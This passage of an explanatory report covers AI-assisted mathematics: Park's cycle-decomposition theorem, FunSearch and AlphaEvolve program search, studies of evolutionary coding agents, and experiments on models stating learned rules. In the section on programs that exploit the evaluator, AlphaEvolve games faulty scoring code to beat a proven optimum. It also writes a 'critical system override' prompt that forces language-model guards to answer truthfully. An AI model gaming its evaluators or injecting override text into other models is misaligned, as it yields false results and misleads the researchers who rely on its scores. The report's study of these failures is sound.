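You can repeat the step with d routes and d parallel arcs. Each split divides a bundle of parallel arcs into two directions, and after d − 1 splits every arc at a point has its own direction. At each split, a route's *total* is how much it raises the new coordinate in one full circuit, and that total must share no factor greater than 1 with m. Park proves that for odd m you can always choose totals that differ from a multiple of m by 1 or 2, which is enough because an odd number shares no factor greater than 1 with either.

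When m is even, every total has to be odd, and the first split fails if the number of routes is also odd. On a ring of four points with three routes, choosing one route at each point makes four choices in all, and choosing two makes eight. Neither works, because three odd totals always add up to an odd number. With four routes and two choices at each point, the totals can all be odd, since 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8.

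Park avoided the problem in a paper dated 17 September 2026. For odd dimensions of 7 or more, he starts with one route broken into two loops, which makes the number of loops even. He carries out all the splits and then joins the two loops by changing directions at m³ − m² − 4m + 7 points. For m = 8 that is 423 points in any of these dimensions, although even the seven-dimensional grid has more than two million. Separate constructions cover dimensions 3 and 5. The resulting theorem is that a solution exists for every m of 3 or more in every dimension of 2 or more.

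The theorem also applies to networks other than grids. The networks must all have the same number of points, at least three, and must all split into the same number of directed Hamiltonian cycles. Combining several of them so that each step moves in just one produces a network that also splits into directed Hamiltonian cycles.

Park's disclosure says that AI "contributed extensively" to the proofs, the finite calculations, the Lean formalization and the writing. He used GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Codex for odd m, and GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra for even m. He chose the research direction and the proof strategy himself, reviewed the mathematics and takes sole responsibility for the results.

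The general theorem also has a Lean proof. It relies on 106 finite calculations for which the reader must trust Lean's compiler as well as its small proof checker.

### What became of Claude's program

Later work replaced Claude's odd-size program. Ho's rule uses a different table, and Aquino-Michaels found new rules for both odd and even m. In Park's final paper, the odd three-dimensional case is one instance of coordinate splitting.

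The later rules were also soon improved or replaced. Aquino-Michaels improved on Ho's within days. Park replaced his March rule for even m in the written proof of the general theorem, because he needed a three-dimensional solution that agrees with a prescribed arrangement at four points. The Lean proof still uses the March rule, since it requires only that some solution exists.

The grouping into layers stayed in use longer. GPT-5.4 Pro took it from Knuth's note, along with Claude's word for a layer, "fiber". Park uses the same layers but describes his work as independent, so his use of them can't be credited to Claude's log.

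The general theorem also isn't evidence that people can extend a result like Claude's without AI, since Park used newer models throughout. Someone who only wants three routes for m = 101 can still run Claude's program, without the theorem or the newer models.

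## Systems that search for programs: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

When Claude worked on Knuth's problem, it wrote programs, ran them and decided what to try next. In program search, the model only writes the programs. Ordinary code runs them and selects what to try next, so the loop can repeat thousands or millions of times without human supervision.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, made the method well known. Newer systems have surpassed it, but its main example is still the easiest way to see how the loop works.

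### The loop, step by step

The example is the *cap set problem*, which concerns lists of n numbers, called vectors, where each number is 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors form a line if, in every position, their entries are all the same or all different, as with 00, 01 and 02. A cap set is a collection of vectors that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for each n. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6.

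Before the loop starts, a person writes three pieces of code. Ernest Davis (2024) describes them for this problem in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. The *skeleton* sorts all the vectors by a priority number, then goes down the list and keeps each vector unless it would complete a line with two already kept. The evaluator counts the vectors in the finished set. The *seed program* is a first, usually trivial, version of the function that assigns the priorities. The model changes only this function.

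If the seed gives every vector the same priority and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, the skeleton keeps exactly the vectors that contain no 2. Three of these vectors can't form a line, because they would need three different values wherever they differ, and they have only 0 and 1. Any vector with a 2 is rejected because it completes a line with two vectors already kept, one made by changing all its 2s to 0s and the other by changing them all to 1s. In dimension 8, there are 2^8 vectors without a 2, so this seed scores 256.

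Each round then has four steps:

1. The loop takes two high-scoring priority functions from its store.
2. It puts them in a prompt, labelled as versions 1 and 2, and the language model writes version 3.
3. The skeleton runs with the new function, and the evaluator scores the result.
4. If the function ran properly, it goes into the store with its score, and later rounds can pick it.

FunSearch also divided its store into separate groups, so that an early success in one group didn't crowd out different ideas in the others.

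Searching for a program that builds a set can work better than searching for the set directly. There are 6,561 vectors in dimension 8, and a search that adds or removes one vector at a time soon reaches a set that no single change improves. A function of ten or twenty lines is too short to handle each vector separately, so it has to compute priorities from the vectors' entries. Vectors with similar patterns get similar priorities, and a change to one condition alters hundreds of priorities at once. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless irregular objects where a search gets stuck may have none, so a search over short programs tends to avoid them.

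The FunSearch team put this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Davis calls that a red herring. A program that tries every possible collection of vectors and prints the largest cap set would take about 40 lines and be right for every n, though it would run for an absurdly long time. Davis is right, because shortness favours structure over long lists but doesn't favour a rule over a search program. In practice, the evaluator's time limit excludes brute force, but only on problems too big for brute force to finish.

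### What FunSearch found

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8, where the previous record was 496. Anyone can check it with a short program. Each pair of vectors has exactly one third vector that would complete a line, so the program goes through the 130,816 pairs and confirms that none of those third vectors is in the set. In this report's terms, the set is an instance that serves as its own certificate.

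Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with n. Its size grows roughly like γ^n for some number γ, and the vectors without 2s show that γ is at least 2. The new 512-point set doesn't improve the best known lower bound on γ. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a larger cap set, so the 512-point set yields one with 512² points in dimension 16, and so on. This shows that γ is at least 512^(1/8), about 2.181, but mathematicians already had a construction that gave 2.2180.

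The progress on γ came from another FunSearch result, a large *admissible set*, which is a finite collection of vectors that can be used to construct large cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions, by an older theorem. This set raised the lower bound to 2.2184. Jordan Ellenberg, an expert on cap sets and a member of the team, then read the priority function and noticed that it relied on a symmetry nobody had known about. He restricted the search to symmetric sets, where one decision settles a whole group of vectors, so the same amount of computation can find larger sets. This raised the bound to 2.2202.

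The best upper bound is 2.756, so the two steps together closed about 0.4% of the gap. How the second step happened matters more than its size. A person read a program, found an idea in it that wasn't obvious from its output, and used the idea to raise the lower bound further. As Davis points out, this was possible only because FunSearch produces readable code.

FunSearch also produced something closer to a rule, in *online bin packing*. Items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before anyone knows the size of the next. The usual method puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. On one large benchmark, this method used 3.79% more bins than the optimum, while FunSearch's function used 0.03% more. On a smaller benchmark, the figures were 5.81% and 5.30%. The function runs on any list of items without a language model, but it isn't guaranteed to do well on lists unlike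 those used to evaluate it.

### Davis's criticism against the record

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his review in January 2024, a few weeks after the announcement, and thought the excitement was unwarranted. His best argument was that the model did nothing resembling mathematics. Nobody told it that it was working on cap sets. It was given two functions and wrote a third, more than a million times. Davis wrote that a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have had no chance to use its abilities.

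Unlike FunSearch, its successor AlphaEvolve puts advice and feedback in the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from the model, where FunSearch used millions, and that it benefits from stronger models, which FunSearch did not.

The FunSearch team also tried replacing the language model with hand-written random edits. That version did surprisingly well after 1.5 million attempts, but it was far slower. On one admissible set, the best FunSearch run started 1,161 points below the optimum. It was 468 below after 840 calls to the model and 75 below after 88,548 calls, and it reached the optimum after about 1.7 million. The random edits needed more than a million attempts to get within 800. So the model was useful because it proposed promising edits more often than random editing did, which is less than mathematical understanding but still very valuable.

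Davis's forecasts have been less accurate. He judged FunSearch "one of the most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics, and saw essentially no reason to expect it or any related technique to help with engineering problems. Program search has since become an active field with several open-source systems, and one program found this way runs in Google's data centres.

AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that Google uses to schedule computing jobs. For each new job, it ranks the machines by comparing what the job needs with what each machine has free. A bad choice can leave a machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors, which wastes the memory. In the May 2025 AlphaEvolve white paper, Novikov and colleagues report that the function had already been in use for more than a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. The function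 runs without a language model. Google's engineers can read and debug it, which was one reason they preferred it to a neural network. Nobody has proved that it is the best possible function, but scheduling doesn't require such a proof.

Davis also asked how many problems the team had tried besides the four it reported, since the FunSearch article didn't give a number. The November 2025 study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems partly answers that question for the newer system.

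### AlphaEvolve's two modes

The 67 problems Georgiev and colleagues reported include even those they tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. It found no counterexample to any of the well-known open conjectures they gave it, and it fell far short of the known best on some solved problems. One was to find the longest sequence of +1s and −1s that meets a certain balance condition. The longest possible has 1,160 terms, and AlphaEvolve reached 200 on its own and 380 after a hint about what kind of sequence to try.

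Most of the runs used search mode. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. It usually starts from the best object that earlier programs found, so the final record may come from a chain of programs, each good at one stage of the search. The team used this mode whenever they didn't need to interpret the program or apply it to other problem sizes.

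The search produces a solution to one case of a problem, sometimes an impressive one. On a 64 by 64 grid, other researchers had found 110 points of which no three form an isosceles triangle. They suspected that 112 was possible but had not found it after months of trying. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, with advice that the answer was probably almost symmetric and had most of its points near the edge. A short program can verify the result by checking every set of three points.

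Instances of this kind can be hard to build on. In a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1446 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 integers. Mathematicians soon raised it to 1.1731 using methods closer to the older hand-made constructions than to AlphaEvolve's set.

In generalizer mode, the evaluator runs each program on many problem sizes and averages the scores. The prompt shows the outputs of the best programs so far for a few small sizes. The team got more general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve fewer examples, and only small ones. They don't prove why, but it may be because AlphaEvolve had fewer answers to copy into its programs.

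A textbook problem makes a good test. You stack n identical blocks, each 1 unit long, at the edge of a table, and want the top block to stick out as far as possible without the stack falling. The team gave AlphaEvolve only the scoring code, with no mention of blocks. In a few iterations it arrived at this rule, up to a tiny safety margin that the scoring code required: counting from the bottom, block k sticks out by

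½ (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

With four blocks, the overhangs are 1/8, 7/24, 13/24 and 25/24 of a block length, so the top block is entirely past the edge of the table. The rule works because each block sits as far out as it can while the blocks above it still balance on its end. The first version of AlphaEvolve's program calculated the positions one by one from that balance condition, and the next version replaced the calculation with the formula. This is a step from individual cases to a general rule, but the answer has long been in textbooks and the model may have recognized it.

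### A new rule with a proof from other systems

The best new result in this mode concerns *Kakeya sets*. For a prime p, there are p³ points (x, y, z) whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, and all arithmetic is done modulo p. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to build one with as few points as possible. For primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most (2p³ + 7p² − 1)/8 points, or at most 53 of the 125 points when p = 5.

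Call a number a square if it is the remainder of some perfect square modulo p, and count 0 as one. Let g = (p − 1)/4. The main part of the set consists of the points for which

x² + y + z + g and x² + y − z + g

are both squares. The rest lies in the plane x = 0. It consists of the points there for which y + z² is a square, together with the points there that have z = 0.

School algebra is enough to see why this works. Follow a line that starts at (0, y₀, z₀) and moves by (1, b, c) at each step. After t steps, the two expressions are

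t² + (b + c)t + y₀ + z₀ + g and t² + (b − c)t + y₀ − z₀ + g.

You can choose y₀ and z₀ to complete both squares, so that the expressions become (t + (b + c)/2)² and (t + (b − c)/2)². Both are squares for every t, so the whole line lies in the set. This covers every direction in which x changes, and the points in the plane x = 0 cover the others in a similar way. The set takes up about a quarter of the space because about half the numbers modulo p are squares and a point's two expressions must both be squares.

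The argument works for any value of g, but g changes how much the pieces overlap in the plane x = 0, and so the size of the set. For p = 5, setting g to 0 would give 55 points, and AlphaEvolve's choice gives 53. Seeing that the set contains all the lines is much easier than counting its points for every p.

Google DeepMind's reasoning system Deep Think took AlphaEvolve's program and derived a formula for the size, with a proof. The team checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes, and another system, AlphaProof, then formalized the proof in Lean. The result does well in all three senses. Anyone can run the construction for any suitable prime and check it without AI, and a reader who sees the completed squares can try the same idea on other problems.

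In four dimensions, only part of this division of labour worked. AlphaEvolve again found a construction, and Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a much deeper subject. There was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand, as they also did in five dimensions.

The improvements are small. In each of these dimensions, the two largest terms in the formula for the set's size match those of a construction that Bukh and Chao published in 2021, and only the smaller terms are better. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set agrees with theirs almost everywhere after a change of variables, although the team hadn't given it Bukh and Chao's paper.

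People did more of the work on the closely related *Nikodym sets*. AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces, which Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, added a probabilistic argument, and got a better result than AlphaEvolve's or the previous record. In another experiment, on a version of the problem with a known answer, AlphaEvolve fell well short until the team told it how small a set was possible. It then found sets of about that size. Claude also had the advantage of knowing that an answer existed when it worked on Knuth's problem.

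### When a program for every size is not a rule

The team describe asking for a general program on about ten of the 67 problems. The results varied a lot:

| Problem | What AlphaEvolve's general program did |
|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | Gave the known formula |
| Kakeya sets | Gave new constructions, which Deep Think proved correct |
| Nikodym sets | Gave a complicated construction that people simplified and improved |
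| Overlapping thin triangles | Adapted a known construction to more sizes, after a hint that named it |
| A maximal inequality | Reached a known value, then needed hints to get closer to the optimum |
| Projections of random variables | Produced bell-shaped patterns that led mathematicians to a general theorem |
| Electrons on a sphere | Made a starting guess, then ran a numerical optimiser |
| Sums and products modulo p | Beat the expected growth rate at the sizes tested, but probably not beyond |
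| Points and lines | Rediscovered the standard grid |
| Olympiad tiling | Was optimal when n is a perfect square and unreliable otherwise |

The electron problem is a clear case of a general program that contains a search. The task is to place N points on a sphere so that their total electrical energy is as low as possible. The team asked for short, readable programs and averaged the scores over 21 values of N up to 500. Most of the programs spread the points roughly evenly and then improved the positions by gradient descent, a standard search method that repeatedly adjusts the points to lower the energy. The team found it hard to prove anything about the results for large N. In a similar problem about keeping points far apart, the programs were often part table and part search, with separate code for certain small N followed by an optimiser.

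In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write N! as a product of N factors, making the smallest factor as large as possible. The team let it call a program by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland. AlphaEvolve called the program once for a good starting point, then improved the result with its own methods. For N = 200, the smallest factor rose from 56 to 59, the best possible. Without Sutherland's program, AlphaEvolve came up with elaborate methods but never found his.

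On a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve's results depended on which grid sizes the evaluator tested. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n by n grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. An easy construction needs 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the optimum is n + 2√n − 3, or 2,112 tiles for the 2025 by 2025 grid in the original question. The prompt asked for a program for all n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve's programs became optimal on perfect squares, but the one the team tested on other sizes performed inconsistently on them. Some of the programs built the answer directly, and others worked without identifying the principle behind it.

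The result on sums and products modulo p was misleading in a different way. AlphaEvolve's construction beat the known growth rate for primes near a billion, but the mathematicians who analysed it concluded that the advantage came from small effects that fade extremely slowly as p grows. Numbers near a billion can still be too small to reveal a long-term pattern, which is much the same reason Pólya's conjecture failed.

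### Programs that exploit the evaluator

A program may score well because of a fault in the scoring code. In the team's first experiment, AlphaEvolve proposed mathematical functions, and the evaluator estimated certain areas under them by sampling. AlphaEvolve eventually produced very irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the sampling estimated their areas incorrectly.

A subtler case involved the minimum density of triangles that a network can have for a given density of links. Mathematicians already know the exact curve for this minimum. The team asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks, plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines, and gave a better score for a smaller area under the lines. The true curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below the curve, where no network exists. AlphaEvolve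 placed its points to cut off as much area as it could and scored better than the proven optimum. When the team replaced the straight lines with a bound that is valid between the points, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

The team noticed because they already knew the right answer. On an open problem, a score slightly too good to be true could be mistaken for a discovery. This is one reason to check the final object with separate, stricter code, as the team did in several experiments.

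In one logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve's program had to question three guards, played by cheap language models. AlphaEvolve found the perfect strategy within minutes, but the guards kept getting complicated questions wrong, so the strategy earned $83 on average instead of $110. After some rewording, AlphaEvolve wrote a question that included a "critical system override" and an order to tell the truth. This earned the full $110, but it wouldn't work on guards who follow the rules of the puzzle.

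### What the evolved programs contain

A final score doesn't show whether a run produced a new idea or adjusted the numbers in an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded and examined 121 runs of four program-search systems, with five language models, on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs. The systems did not include AlphaEvolve, whose code is not public.

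In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines that had already been deleted from an ancestor of the same program. This share grew over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. This suggests that the models often return to ideas they have already tried, although an identical line can be part of a different idea. Perhaps they do so because the prompt doesn't list what was removed from earlier versions.

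The most common kind of edit was a change to numerical settings. In the median run on the mathematical problems, the best program's length rose by a third and its number of numerical constants by 70%. To find out how much this tuning mattered, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs, froze everything but the constants, and gave a standard optimiser 24 attempts to adjust them. The optimiser matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. In one case it reached 0.886, while the full run had ended at 0.521.

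Much of the later work in these runs was therefore ordinary tuning, which needs no language model. A change to a program's overall structure was more likely to raise the score than most other edits. Adding an outside library seemed even more useful, with about 3.6 times the odds of an improvement. That figure is uncertain because it is based on 104 edits labelled by a language model, and this was the only label on which human checkers didn't agree well with the model. If the figure holds up, it fits what happened with Sutherland's program: calling good existing code is often the quickest way to a better score, but it adds little that a reader could learn from.

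### Does the loop need to be elaborate?

Several 2026 studies tested whether such systems do better than asking the model many times. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system with dozens of settings. It used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper and allowed each method $20 per problem. One simple method asked the model for a fresh program every time and kept the best. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores.

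Fresh sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with random earlier programs did so on six. These exact counts could easily change, because the study could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably at much lower cost. But in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres touching a central one, and none of the cheaper runs got past 438.

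How a problem was set up mattered more than the choice of method. On one problem, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 but no further. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a very simple loop. It keeps only the best program so far, asks the model for hundreds of edits to it, and replaces it whenever an edit scores at least as well. One test problem was to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Using a small open model, the loop reached 2.63598 in under five hours, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. It also slightly beat AlphaEvolve on a second problem, but stayed well behind on a third, about sums and differences, scoring 1.1095 against 1.1584.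 Plain repeated sampling did clearly worse than the loop on the circles and about as well on sums and differences.

Beck and colleagues used a different model for each problem, so their results don't show which problems suit the method. But both studies give reason to doubt that the elaborate parts of these systems explain their successes. On these problems, most of the value seems to come from a capable model and from people supplying a good evaluator and a well-chosen formulation of the problem.

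These comparisons have a large gap on the question of reusable rules. The goal of every mathematical problem in them is one good object of a fixed size or one good bound, not a program that works for every n. No such comparison has shown whether a simple loop would also have found the Kakeya construction.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Even studies that report their failures, such as the one by Georgiev and colleagues, mostly give the best result for each problem and rarely say how many runs it took. Readers therefore can't tell whether another attempt would succeed. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this by going back to 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and giving a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but almost none was identical to the original, and they typically reached about three-quarters of its score.

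The list also leaves out much of the human help. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as where to put the larger circles. Gideoni and colleagues reached the published record in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. AlphaEvolve beat a record on *difference bases*, sets of integers whose differences include every number up to some limit, only after the team had shown it code for a classical construction. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge this help, and say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it.

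For a program that people intend to reuse, the most serious omission is its performance on untested inputs. The programming contests in Pelleriti and colleagues' study allow a direct test, because each has hidden cases for the final judging. Two of the four systems produced programs that fitted the public cases at the expense of the hidden ones on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both produced programs that improved on the public cases, but on the hidden cases OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

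## Experiments on whether models can write down the rules they learn

When researchers run program search on an open problem, they can't compare the result with the true rule, because nobody knows it. In a controlled experiment, they choose the rule themselves and give a model examples of it. They can then test separately whether the model can give right answers for new inputs, write down a rule that gives right answers, and write down the rule that produced its own answers.

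People can also state a correct rule without having used it to get their answer. Someone who knows by heart that 9 × 7 is 63 may explain, when asked, that you add up nine sevens. That explanation is correct, and you could program a computer with it, but the person got the answer from memory.

### Proposing a rule and following it

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, gave GPT-4 puzzles like this one, in which a hidden rule turns each list on the left into the list on the right:

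```
[97, 97, 97, 97]            →  [97, 97, 97]
[4, 4, 4]                   →  [4, 4]
[33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66]    →  []
[76, 42, 17, 76, 17]        →  [76, 17]
```

GPT-4 proposed removing the last copy of each number, which fits all four lines. A person who tried the same puzzle proposed keeping only numbers that had already appeared earlier in the list. That rule also fits, but the two can give different results on other lists. For [1, 2, 2, 1], GPT-4's rule gives [1, 2] and the person's gives [2, 1].

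In the main experiment, GPT-4 proposed up to five rules at a time, and ordinary code ran each rule on the given examples. For list and grid puzzles, GPT-4 first translated its English rule into Python. The best rule then went back to GPT-4 with the examples that rule had got wrong, for up to three rounds. Qiu and colleagues compared this method with asking GPT-4 for the answers directly. The table gives the share of puzzles on which each method got every unseen example right.

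| Puzzles | What the hidden rule does | GPT-4 answers directly | Code runs GPT-4's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | Decides which objects set off a machine | 28% | 59% |
| MiniSCAN | Translates made-up words into colour names | 0% | 85% |
| List Functions | Turns one list into another | 40% | 61% |
| MiniARC | Turns one 5 by 5 coloured grid into another | 14% | 15% |

On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 got 62% of individual answers right when it answered directly, but it never got a whole puzzle right. That is what you would expect from a model that often guesses well but doesn't apply one rule consistently. When code applied the rule instead, every answer was right in most puzzles.

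Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4 apply its own rules itself instead of running them as code. On MiniSCAN, the share of fully solved puzzles fell from more than 80% to almost zero. The same rules had worked when a computer ran them, so GPT-4 could write a correct rule that it couldn't reliably follow. This is a strong practical reason to turn the rules into programs, which apply them consistently even to long inputs.

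The method did badly on the coloured grids. In one puzzle, a yellow object falls to the bottom of the grid, and any row it completes disappears, as in Tetris. People described it in roughly those words, while GPT-4 listed conditions about which numbers to replace when their neighbours are zero. On individual MiniARC answers, direct answering scored 33%, compared with 19% for the written rules.

GPT-4 also tended to repair a failed rule by adding an exception. In one case its first rule was to remove every 2 from a list, and its second was to remove 6 if the list had one and otherwise remove 2. Repairs like this move the rule towards a lookup table of individual cases, and they can't fix a first guess that was entirely wrong.

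### Newer models, and choosing which examples to see

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and more recent tests better show how well models find rules from examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives a model either worked examples or a plain statement of the change. Most models did better with the statement alone than with 512 examples alone. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 87.7% with the examples and 83.7% with the statement.

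By 2025 a leading model could learn an unfamiliar rule from examples about as well as it could follow one it was told. But even when told the rule, it got about one question in six wrong, which a correct program wouldn't. Those scores measure only whether the model's answers were right. The benchmark separately checks whether the rule in a model's explanation reproduces the examples and whether it matches the true change. Models didn't dismiss the strange examples as noise, so their failures came from working out the wrong rule.

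*CodeARC* (2025) also lets the model gather more examples. Each of its 1,114 tasks hides a function. The model starts with a few inputs and outputs, calls the function on inputs of its own choice, and writes code meant to behave the same way. A separate tool then looks for inputs on which the code and the function give different outputs, and the model can use these results to fix the code. The tasks include no description in words, which makes it harder for the model to reproduce an answer from its training.

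The choice of inputs matters because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) presents a systematic way to choose them. The method starts with programs that are likely according to a language model, gives more weight to those that fit the examples so far, and selects the next input that should best narrow down the remaining programs. In the list puzzle above, [1, 2, 2, 1] would be a good choice because the two proposed rules give different outputs for it, while another list without repeats wouldn't help distinguish them. On CodeARC, this method raised accuracy for most of the models tested, by up to 22 percentage points, and used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

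Those gains came without any improvement in the models. Models therefore sometimes fail to write down a rule because they weren't given the right examples, and a person can often fix that with little effort.

The grid puzzles that GPT-4 failed to solve are a small version of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must transform a new one in the same way. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), a model writes about 3,000 Python programs for each puzzle, then makes about 3,000 attempts to repair programs that failed on the example pairs. Every program runs on the new grid and votes for the output it produces. Votes are weighted in proportion to how many example pairs the program gets right, and the output with the highest total is chosen as the answer.

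That vote selects an output grid for only one input, and the programs that produced it may give quite different outputs on the next input. Anyone who wants a reusable rule still has to pick one program, preferably one that gets every example right, and test it further.

### Rules a model learns in training

In all of these tests, the model has the examples in its prompt when it looks for a rule. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can also state a rule it learned in training, with no examples in the prompt.

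Researchers chose 19 simple functions on whole numbers, such as x + 14 and x / 3 rounded down, and gave each a meaningless six-letter name. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on 96,000 short Python documents. A typical document printed the value of one function at one input, such as 6 for the divide-by-3 function at 19. No document defined any of the functions, and the model never practised giving a definition.

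After training GPT-3.5, the researchers asked it what each named function computes. It could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones that multiply and then add. In a further run it also did well on functions with large, arbitrary constants, such as x + 883, which suggests that it wasn't only recognizing functions it had seen many times before.

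In a harder version, each document showed three outputs from one of two very simple functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, without naming either. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, it did poorly, though better than chance.

The training data contained only individual values, but a person could ask the fine-tuned model for a one-line program that computes every value, then run it without the model. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-3.5 uses the formula when it predicts an output, though. It might use one mechanism to predict outputs and another to recognize which familiar function they resemble. To find out, researchers have to examine the network itself or design a test that distinguishes these possibilities.

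GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. That comparison doesn't show how current models would perform, because GPT-3.5 had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

### Good predictions of orbits without the law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also applies to tides, comets and falling objects.

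They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters, which made it tiny beside a commercial model, and it saw only coordinates. Its task was to predict where each planet would be next. It did this extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. (R² measures how closely predictions match the truth, and 1 is perfect.)

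The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the strength of the gravitational force. If it already relied on Newton's law, it should need few examples, because force is a simple function of quantities it would already be computing. To see what it had learned, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its force predictions for five samples of solar systems.

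Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different nonsensical formula for each of the five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search was able to find it.

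They also ran a small test on three commercial models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the force at ten of them without saying that it was a force, and asked for the other values. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could no doubt write out Newton's law if someone asked for it, so the difficulty was recognizing that it applied. But the researchers asked for hundreds of numbers and never for a formula, so the test is weak evidence about whether a model could have written the rule as a program.

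The result for the orbit network is more solid, though its cause was quite specific. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the trouble to how the network received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each one as a separate symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring intervals had no more in common than distant ones. The network had to learn the geometry of space from scratch and learned it only roughly, so it had no accurate distances to compute a force from.

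Liu and colleagues trained a new network on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. They gave it plain numbers and added small random errors to its inputs during training, so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. The network predicted well, but they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from its internal activity much more precisely than the force, so it had in effect learned Kepler's description of the orbit's shape.

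To get Newton, they restricted what the network could see. With 100 past positions available, fitting an ellipse works very well. With only the last two, there isn't enough information to fit one in that way, but there is enough for Newton's law. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (Δt)² × (acceleration),

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. With two positions, the researchers could read the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999, against about 0.9 with 100 positions.

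The network that saw more history, which learned Kepler's rule, made better long-range predictions because fitting a whole curve smooths out small errors. Anyone who chose between the two networks by their prediction scores would have picked that one. Both rules are correct for a single planet, but only Newton's carries over to other problems, and scores on single planets don't measure that.

Even the successful network doesn't output the rule it learned as a formula. Liu and colleagues found the force because they knew what to look for. They point out that a system for discovering unknown laws would also need to search a network's activity for simple relationships and write them as formulas.

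### MIPS: from a small network to Python

A method called MIPS carries out such a step automatically for very small networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, built it to turn a trained network into a Python program without anyone inspecting the network. It uses *recurrent* networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that they update after each item. The method has four stages:

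1. **Training.** MIPS trains networks of many sizes and looks for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. **Simplification.** Many different settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same behaviour. MIPS converts the weights to a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
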